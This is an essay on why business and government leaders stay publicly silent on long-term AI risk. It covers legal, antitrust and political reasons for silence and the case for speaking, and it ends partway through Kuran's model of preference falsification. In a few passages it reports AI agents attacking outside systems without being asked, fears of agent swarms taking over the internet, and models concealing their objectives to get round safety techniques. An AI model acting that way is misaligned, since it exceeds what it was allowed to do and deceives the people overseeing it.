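# Public silence on AI risk among business and government leaders, and what employees expect from them

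## What public silence on AI risk is, and who speaks and who does not

Public silence on AI risk means that a business or government leader has made no public statement about the large harms that more capable artificial intelligence might do. The term covers only what leaders say in public, so a silent leader may be worried, unworried or undecided. Since 2023, the heads of several companies that build AI have warned that it could cause catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Most other executives, including some who lead the largest technology firms, have said little or nothing about that possibility.

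These harms are usually called long-term AI risks, although some of the people who warn about them have the next few years in mind. One kind is loss of human control, in which AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them and people cannot stop them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He was extrapolating from an incident earlier that year, in which agents from OpenAI, a rival company, attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

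Mass-casualty misuse is a different danger because the AI does what a person wants. Amodei told the US Congress in 2023 that AI could enable the creation of bioweapons within two to three years. Another danger is extreme concentration of power. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2024 that he stayed up at night worrying about an untrustworthy government or company having very strong AI. Leaders have also spoken about mass unemployment. Amodei said in 2025 that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected these remarks in a company-by-company record that runs to November 2025.

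### Silence, neutrality, acknowledgement, warning, reassurance

Silence means making no public statement on an issue, whatever one believes about it. An executive who often speaks publicly can still be silent on one issue. In April 2024 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote to shareholders that the benefits of generative AI "will astound us all". Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late-2024 survey of what technology executives had said about extinction, lists him as silent on that risk. Silence is hard to prove. Obsolete also found no statement from C.C. Wei, head of the chipmaker TSMC, but it may have missed one. Leaders also don't always choose to be silent. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, and the Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company to avoid the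 media unless it had approval.

Declared neutrality is saying publicly that one will take no position, and audiences judge it differently from silence. No executive in Obsolete's survey declared neutrality on extinction. The closest was Apple's Tim Cook, who called for regulation when *Good Morning America* asked him about the subject in June 2023, but did not answer the question. This counts as silence because he did not tell viewers that Apple takes no view on whether AI could wipe people out.

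An acknowledgement is a public statement that a risk exists or is relevant, with or without a plan to deal with it. In February 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was asked whether AI might go wrong in a way that ended humanity. He replied that "runaway AI, if it happens, it's a real problem", according to a transcript that a reader posted under Obsolete's article. He proposed starting with uses in which humans are unquestionably in charge.

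A warning is a public statement that a risk is serious and calls for action. Amodei's September essay is a clear example. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and he proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

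Reassurance is the opposite, a public statement that a risk is small, remote or under control. In the same week, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips most large AI models run on, dismissed the worries as "made up" (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*).

These terms describe statements better than people, because the same person can say different things at different times. Four months after calling runaway AI a real problem, Nadella told *WIRED* he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could rival people in every area. A company can also acknowledge in a legal document a risk that its head seldom mentions on stage, so counts of what large companies disclose don't show what their leaders say.

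### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to IT Brew (2023), including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field.

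Three of the company heads who signed ran the leading AI laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. Mustafa Suleyman, then at Inflection AI, and Emad Mostaque, then at Stability AI, also signed. At the biggest technology companies, those who signed ranked below the chief executive. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed, but Nadella did not. Google's senior vice-president James Manyika signed, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, noted the absence of Meta's executives, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon. Elon Musk did not sign either, although two co-founders of his AI company xAI did and he had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014.

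The sentence only just qualifies as a warning under the definitions above, because its call to action is so general that it committed no signatory to doing anything in particular. The organisers wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. Their stated aim was the modest one of making it common knowledge how many experts and public figures shared that concern. CIO Dive reported that businesses were rushing to adopt the technology at the time, and that large companies' share prices rose when they announced AI projects.

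### Whose tone has changed, and when

Altman's public position has shifted the most, and in both directions. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he talked of "lights out for all of us" and asked senators for federal licensing of AI. That November he told an interviewer that he did not think everyone was going to go extinct. *The Intelligence Age*, his essay of September 2024, does not mention extinction, and the only specific downside it names is changes in the labour market. In 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and wrote that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable".

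Altman returned to his earlier position on 12 September 2026, the weekend Amodei published his essay. He replied publicly that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the reply and adds that the two men do not agree on very much. In an interview with *Fortune* at about the same time, Altman accepted that AI could escape human control (Umoh, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*). On 23 September, he and Amodei urged world leaders to work together on governing AI (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*).

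Amodei's tone has changed less. Obsolete noted that he too had sounded more optimistic in October 2024, when he published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". He returned to the dangers in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). In it he asked readers to avoid "doomerism", which he likened to religious thinking, and conceded that the risks might never materialise, but he also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Quartz listed the dangers he covered as bioterror, autocracy, labour upheaval and the concentration of wealth. At the time he wanted limited rules while people gathered evidence for stronger ones, but eight months later he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

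Amodei gives two reasons for the change. Since about the summer, he writes, AI has been advancing drastically faster because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, and he saw in the OpenAI incident what a misaligned swarm does. He still thinks slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

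Obsolete had offered a less flattering explanation for the earlier softening, which was that investors, lawyers and the prospect of regulation pressed founders to sound calmer as their companies grew, though the founders may also have changed their minds. The simple form of this explanation fits poorly with the events of 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, issued his strongest warning yet as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) drew a different lesson from the timing, that Amodei was asking for a slower race when his company was winning it. A change in tone, whether calmer or more alarmed, is not conclusive evidence of what a leader believes.

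Hassabis has been the most consistent of the three laboratory heads. In 2023 he compared AI risk with climate change and said the world must not delay its response in the same way. He has since become more urgent, a shift that Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) noted among AI leaders generally in May. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) reports that he spoke at Stanford that month of a "species-level transition" with "little margin for error".

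### Where the company heads stand in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Huang, Musk, Pichai, Zuckerberg and, for OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman. They endorsed internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive fields such as biology, a dedicated team to run those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. Signing was a mild acknowledgement of AI risk. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The shared commitment therefore hides wide differences among the six signatories.

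Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation with compulsory risk assessment, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still rejects a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He also expresses a good deal of hope alongside his warnings, which irritates some who share his worry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential, and asserts rather than argues that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. The same commentary, from 2 December, has a section on OpenAI's wish to also pace development. Altman said at the end of September that OpenAI would put off its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

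Musk joined Altman in backing Amodei's September appeal, The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on ‘reckless’* (2026). He has warned about AI for longer than either of them, and in 2024 he put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent. But in late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that his company, xAI, had said nothing to the public about extreme risks in its own communications.

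Google has a similar split, between Hassabis and Pichai. In July Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) compared it to Wall Street's self-regulator. By October he was stressing the balance between regulation and opportunity, according to *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (The Irish Times, 2026), which described him as DeepMind's co-founder and chair. Pichai, who runs the parent business, said on television in April 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it. At a summit in Paris in February 2025 he said that the biggest risk could be missing out. By signing the accord he acknowledged the risk of AI again, though less strongly than in 2023.

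Zuckerberg and Huang have mostly been reassuring about AI risk. In 2016 Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In April 2024 he made a narrower claim, that nothing the field would build in the next year was close to being an existential risk. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that at the White House he talked about layers of auditing and the need for public confidence. His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, agreed with Altman and Amodei in November that humans should keep authority over society's future. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* describes where the three still differ, including on whether people could give that authority away. Huang compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. On 15 September 2026, at the San Francisco conference where Amodei repeated his call to slow down, Huang's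 advice was "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Two weeks later he sat beside President Trump and said that "safety is how trust is earned".

The views of the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Apple are harder to determine. None of the three companies is on Deutscher's list of signatories, and their leaders' clearest remarks about extinction, or clearest omissions, date from 2023 and 2024. Remarks by others at Amazon and Microsoft help only a little. Amazon's chairman, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Microsoft's head of AI said AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months, according to a *Fortune* headline that ran beside Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. That forecast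 is about jobs and doesn't show what Nadella now thinks about losing control of AI.

### Builders and buyers

All of these people run companies that build AI or sell the chips and computing it needs. They are far fewer than the executives whose companies only buy and use AI. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, can test its models before anyone outside sees them and can decide to hold one back. If its chief executive says nothing about a danger its models pose, the public may be missing information that few others have.

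A retailer or a bank that licenses a chatbot is in a different position. Its chief executive probably knows no more about loss of control than any other newspaper reader, and could not slow frontier AI development. The executive's silence may reflect private worry, but it may as easily mean that the subject has never come up or seems like somebody else's job. Buyers also act on AI safety without speaking publicly about it. Deutscher notes that more than 250 Fortune 500 executives gave input to a framework for AI safety audits by the startup AIUC. This is some evidence that they pay attention to the safety of AI products, but it doesn't show whether they worry about extinction. Buyers' silence does matter to their own staff, who may look to their employer rather than to Anthropic for an account of what AI will do to their work.

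People interpret this record in three ways. Some think silence is prudent, because a leader who speaks up about a distant and disputed danger faces real consequences but changes little. Others think leaders who believe the danger is serious should say so plainly, because employees and the public cannot weigh a judgement they never hear. A third group thinks the warnings serve the interests of the companies that issue them, as Albergotti (2026) argues in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*.

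## The case for staying quiet, and what has happened to leaders who spoke

A chief executive who is uneasy about AI might ask the company's general counsel whether to say so in public. A careful lawyer would point out that the company alone would face any lawsuits or angry senators, while everyone would share any benefit. Several hundred people signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and one more name would change little. On this view, most companies should leave the subject alone, even if their leaders are worried.

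### When chief executives speak

Management scholars have studied the same decision on other subjects. Hambrick and Wowak (2021), in *CEO Sociopolitical Activism*, set out a model of when company heads speak publicly on social or political issues outside their core business. The model starts with the chief executive's own values, because people rarely take a public stand on something they care little about. A leader with strong convictions is more likely to speak if the people the company depends on, above all employees and customers, seem likely to agree, and may hold back if they seem likely to object. In the model, employees and customers who share the leader's stated view then identify more closely with the company and those who don't drift away, so the people around the company gradually come to resemble its head. Academy of Management Today described the possible results of speaking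 out as "a masterstroke, a debacle, or a mixed bag".

*CEO Activism and Firm Value* tested the model on news articles and tweets about the heads of S&P 500 companies. The share of companies whose chief executive had taken a public stand rose from 0.98 per cent in 2011 to 37.53 per cent in 2019. Chief executives' personal beliefs, and how well those beliefs matched their stakeholders', strongly predicted who spoke. *Strategic CEO Activism in Polarized Markets*, which covers 1,188 statements by the heads of 196 firms, favours calculation over conviction as the explanation. Statements made from conviction should closely follow the speaker's own politics, while calculated ones should appear where the company stands to gain, whatever its head believes.

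None of this research is about AI, and it applies better to a bank or a retailer than to a frontier developer, whose core business is AI. For a company that only buys AI, the model's explanation of silence is simply that its leader has no strong view and expects a mixed reaction. Amodei has strong views and many employees who share his concern, so the model would predict that he speaks out. Altman's changes of tone fit either explanation.

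### No special knowledge

Most chief executives have no special knowledge of whether people could lose control of AI. Audiences may still give their forecasts extra weight because of their position, and a bad forecast damages the credibility they need for other things. Experts get forecasts wrong too. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because software would do the job better within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ them. That forecast was about jobs rather than catastrophe, but a lawyer advising a chief executive would still see it as a warning against making predictions.

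A chief executive can acknowledge the risk without making a forecast, by saying that serious people disagree about the danger, that the company can't settle the question, and whose judgement it relies on. Uncertainty is also a much weaker excuse for people who build frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Nobody can check that number, but Amodei, unlike the head of a supermarket, can describe what his company's models do in tests.

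### Investors, evidence and the law

American securities law gives executives a reason to stay quiet that isn't specific to AI. A public company can be liable for a statement that misleads investors about something important, even one its chief executive posts on social media. In 2018 Elon Musk posted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued, and to settle, Musk and Tesla paid $20 million each and Musk stepped down as Tesla's chairman.

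Securities law treats silence more leniently than misleading speech. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use Rule 10b-5(b), a central anti-fraud rule, to sue over a pure omission. They can still sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A chief executive who speaks about the dangers of AI may therefore face claims that the statement left out something investors needed to know. A 1995 statute gives some protection to predictions if the company labels them as such and attaches meaningful cautions. But that protection does not extend to an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, and Anthropic was preparing for one when Amodei published his September essay.

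Yet a company that sells shares must describe the main risks to investors in its prospectus, where leaving out a required fact can be unlawful. Anthropic published its prospectus, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the section on risks took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". As Nolan also reports, it told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

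Once a company has disclosed AI's risks in its prospectus, silence from its chief executive gives it little extra protection, and cheerful reassurance may be the greater legal risk. Anthropic's prospectus does mention existential risk, but Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it does so only briefly. He thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

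Lawyers also worry that a public warning will be used as evidence against the company. Plaintiffs seeking punitive damages commonly try to show that a company knew of a danger and carried on anyway. A chief executive's statement on television that the product might kill people would give them part of that case. But private documents can be just as damaging. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that an old Anthropic slide, revealed in litigation, described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Public silence would not have kept the slide hidden. Silence also carries a legal risk of its own, because American law can punish companies for failing to warn people about known dangers.

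### The subscribers' lawsuit

Lawyers' most specific worry is antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly can look like such an agreement. Executives have also got into trouble for public remarks alone. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition law, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts. On a call with stock analysts, Valassis's chief executive had set out the terms on which the company would end a price war. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, even though its rival had not agreed to anything.

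On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had each publicly agreed with the essay on the day it appeared. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs treat this exchange as a large part of an illegal agreement that would give subscribers less for their money. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* summarised the accusation as "publicly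 agreeing" to slow down together.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The plaintiffs don't object if a company decides by itself to slow down, or if companies ask the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. So even under their theory, a chief executive may warn that AI could end humanity, but legal trouble starts when a rival replies that they should all slow down.

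In early December, the case was less than three months old, the nationwide class was only a proposal, and the theory that replies to an essay can form an illegal agreement was untested.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and, in the essay, asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for one. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and relief from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the Trump administration was describing the idea as "moat-digging", a way to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to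 Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the idea a ruse.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, asked antitrust specialists how the law should treat rival companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety's sake. One suggested answer was that no exemption is needed, because existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation. The specialists also considered whether companies need clearer guidance from regulators, which is currently missing. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them, according to CEI, a free-market research group. The agencies have since asked for comments on a new version. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust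 Debate*, thinks companies already have more room to work together on safety than the argument over a waiver suggests.

Employees of leading AI developers often cite their own lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for not collaborating more, Just Security reports. The International Center for Law & Economics gives a possible example from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety but included only models already on the market, perhaps because of antitrust worries. This evidence deserves some caution, because frontier developers have an interest in saying that the law constrains them, and it concerns cooperation more than speech. Antitrust law gives leaders a good reason to choose their words carefully when they answer a rival, but only a weak reason to say nothing about the danger of AI.

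### Investors, customers and recruits

Investors may not want to own a company whose head says it should move more slowly, and customers may not want to buy a product that its maker calls dangerous. Recruits could avoid an employer that seems to be in political trouble. Warnings also irritate leaders who would rather sound positive. Mills reported that some AI executives privately fear that talk of handing decisions to machines feeds a public backlash against the whole technology. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that Huang and Nadella have been trying to build a more hopeful message in response to that backlash.

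Anthropic's warnings do not appear to have driven investors away. The company was worth nearly $1 trillion when it first announced that it had filed for a share sale, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*. Its October filing, reported in PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026), came weeks after its chief executive had argued for a slowdown. Mowshowitz found in the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

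*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO-day price on 25 November, the day Amodei was disputing a story about AI and free will. But newly listed shares fall for many reasons, and one day's price is very weak evidence for any one of them.

Investors may have been relaxed about Amodei's call because it committed Anthropic to do so little unilaterally. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic's example may also be less reassuring for a retailer, because customers who dislike what Amodei says may still want Claude, whereas a shopper who dislikes what a grocer says can go to another shop. Researchers have tested in experiments how people react to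 companies that take a stand, mostly on subjects other than AI.

### Political reprisal

Anthropic's warnings are only one of the two main sources of its trouble with the US government, although it is the obvious case for a lawyer to cite in favor of staying quiet.

Officials began openly attacking those warnings in October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the technology. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that the company was using "fear-mongering" to get regulation that suited it. The attacks grew sharper after Amodei's appeal in September 2026. Trump described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel". That month a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that the adviser named Amodei as a founder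 of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money, and wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline". Amodei has denied being a member. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between him and the president, and one said Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump.

The dispute over military use did more concrete damage. Anthropic would not agree to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had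 retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Anthropic's warnings have brought it insults and a hostile memo, while its refusal over military use cost it federal business. The two may be connected, because officials who already disliked Amodei's warnings may have been more willing to punish him over the contract. His politics also matter. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates found him an easy target partly because of his politics, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all called for slower development without becoming the main villain.

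Anthropic considers reprisal possible. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's statement to investors that its public positions and its executives' remarks "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". The company listed possible consequences such as investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Lawyers write such lists broadly to cover what might happen as well as what already has. The filing also mentions an FTC inquiry, but no public evidence shows that the inquiry was a response to the company's warnings about AI risk.

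Anthropic told investors it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy. Its head was not completely shut out. Five days after the report about the memo, he was at the White House to sign the safety accord with Trump.

### Being misread

Long-term AI risk is hard to discuss briefly, and a leader who has discussed it for years leaves many statements that others can quote. On 25 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that a view had become common inside Anthropic. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees thought humanity would hand some authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Critics told Axios this was a slippery slope towards giving up free will.

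The report also quoted Amodei, who had argued in a February interview for handing decisions to AI where lives and safety are at stake. That month he also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading scientific research and giving people orders, and in an essay that year he described a possible economy in which AI systems decide how to distribute resources. The report included his remark that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where humans make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that he had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it.

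Amodei answered on X the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up self-determination. According to the *Newsweek* report *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he argued that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He added that some automation may need to slow or stop, especially when AI helps build its successors without enough human supervision. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while changing nothing in their products. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its story.

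Most of the quoted remarks are about particular tasks, and "surrendering human free will" was a critic's phrase that ended up in the headline. But a system that decides how an economy allocates its resources is doing something close to governing, so Amodei's distinction does not cover everything he had said. In his reply, he cited earlier work in which he defended democratic oversight. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

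Declining the interviews would have only partly protected Amodei, because Axios also relied on unnamed insiders and on the slide from litigation, neither of which depended on him speaking in public. His long record also gave him something to point to when he objected. A leader with no public position would have had to ask people to trust a first statement made during the dispute.

### Acting from inside, and Hinton's departure

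Some leaders stay quiet because they think they can do more by acting than by talking. The head of a frontier developer can order more tests or hold back a model, and can probably persuade officials more easily in private than by alarming them in public. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. The race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

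The senior employees who signed the July 2026 statement described the same difficulty when they wrote about the pressure not to slow down alone. If rivals or governments also have to act, somebody has to tell them why, and quiet work inside one company won't do that. Quiet work may still help a lot when the danger comes from that company's own products.

Hinton resigned from Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75, after a decade there. *The New York Times* broke the news on 1 May and reported that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton objected to the suggestion that he meant to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left to talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". He also said that his age had played a part in his decision.

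Hinton's account supports the lawyer's view in one respect, because he found it hard to speak candidly while his words could affect Google, though he did not say the company had silenced him. He became far more outspoken as soon as he left, which also shows how much the public can miss when a founder of the field keeps quiet. Speaking out did him little visible harm, and he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. But he was near the end of his career and had no company to run. A chief executive who resigned to speak would also lose the power to act from inside the company.

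### Leaders who warned and prospered

Warnings about AI have not regularly ruined the leaders who gave them, which weakens the lawyer's case for staying quiet. Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023 and still run their companies, which have grown enormously. Hassabis also signed and now chairs Google DeepMind. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade without driving away the investors in his companies.

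The other two company heads whose signatures stood out in 2023 both left their companies in March 2024. Emad Mostaque resigned from Stability AI when it was short of money and some of its investors were unhappy. Suleyman left Inflection AI for Microsoft and took most of the staff with him. Commercial trouble is enough to explain both departures, and there is no sign that the statement caused either.

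These five show why a rate would mean very little. Someone who counts every later misfortune could say that three of the five suffered, including Amodei because of the political attacks on him. Someone who counts only losses that clearly followed from a warning might say none did. All five also worked in the same industry during a boom, when investors were eager to fund almost anyone who could build a large model. To estimate how much warnings harm the leaders who give them, a researcher would need to compare them with similar leaders who kept quiet. The researcher would also need to know about leaders who wanted to speak but decided the consequences would be too severe, and they leave no public record.

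None of these cases involves a company that only buys AI. Chief executives of such companies have less to contribute on AI risk than Amodei does, and they have no frontier model to keep customers loyal, so his experience is a poor guide to what would happen if they spoke.

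## The case for saying plainly what one believes

The lawyer's advice considers mainly how speaking would affect the company. People who think leaders should say what they believe are concerned first with everyone else, who may be living with a danger that nobody has told them about. They also argue that leaders keep quiet partly because other leaders do. If so, one more leader speaking publicly can matter much more than the lawyer assumes.

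### The duty to warn

A factory manager who learns that a boiler may burst ought to tell the people who work beside it, even if the odds are uncertain and the news will upset them. The duty is strong because the danger is serious, the workers don't know about it, and they could do something if they did, such as keep away. It weakens if any of these conditions is missing, for example if the workers already know about the danger.

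The head of a frontier developer is in much the same position as the manager, because the company sees how its models behave before anyone outside does. One difference is that people can't avoid a global catastrophe by staying at home. But they can vote, press for regulation or refuse to help build the technology. Employees have a stronger claim to be told than the public does, because they do the work and depend on their employer for information about it. An engineer deciding whether to spend five years making models more capable would want to know that the chief executive thinks the work could end in disaster.

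A retailer's chief executive has no inside knowledge about the risk of losing control of AI, but may have some about jobs. If the chief executive expects AI to replace half the call centre's staff within three years, telling the staff would give them time to retrain or look for other work, and they won't learn about the plan from a newspaper.

The duty to speak plainly includes saying how sure one is, because false alarms do harm too. A leader who has no view need only tell staff "I don't know".

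### Whether silence can be a lie

Gabriel Alfour and Connor Leahy (2023), of the London AI company Conjecture, made a harsher argument in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had discussed a halt to AI development with safety researchers, investors and politicians. They wrote that too many of them privately thought progress towards AGI should stop, but judged this infeasible and publicly backed something milder in order to be taken seriously. Alfour and Leahy called this lying, whatever the intention, because it predictably leads others to believe false things. They added that many heads of AI companies will say in private that progress should stop, but won't say so in public because doing so would hurt them in the race. They named none of these people, so readers have to take the claim on trust.

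Many readers objected to the word "lying". One pointed out that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign for $15 without being dishonest, as long as they don't misstate their real preference elsewhere. Another reader, commenting on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, agreed that people should say openly that AI poses a catastrophic risk, but not that they should all call for a pause. This reader argued that climate scientists helped by saying the risk was real, and that pressure on them to endorse particular remedies, such as shrinking the economy, did harm.

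Alfour replied in *On lies and liars* that he counts as a lie anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. He accepted that some lies are justified, such as one told to a murderer who asks where a friend is, but wanted extremely high standards where human extinction is at stake.

The researchers Huppert and Levine define dishonesty more narrowly, as "communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others", according to Chicago Booth. Their definition can include dodging a question. By that definition, an executive who has never mentioned extinction is not being dishonest, but one who changes the subject when asked about it might be.

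Even a direct answer can be hard to classify as candid or evasive. At a Senate hearing in 2023, a senator asked a panel about apocalyptic risks from AI and when they might arise. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, answered that he didn't know. Some commenters suspected he was more worried than he let on, while others thought he was honestly unsure about the timing. One decided that "hiding" described his answer better than "lying".

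As the critics argue, a leader who stays silent is usually not lying in the ordinary sense of the word. But the silence still deprives people of information they would have acted on.

### When informed people hide their views

A board setting a budget for AI safety relies on what its executives tell it. Voters judging a proposed law and graduates choosing a career rely partly on what the industry says in public. If the people who know most mention only the benefits, boards, voters and graduates will all tend to underestimate the danger, even if they reason carefully.

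The economist Timur Kuran gave the name preference falsification to expressing in public a view other than one's private one because of social pressure. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used it to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In his model, a person choosing what to say in public adds up two things:

V = R + N

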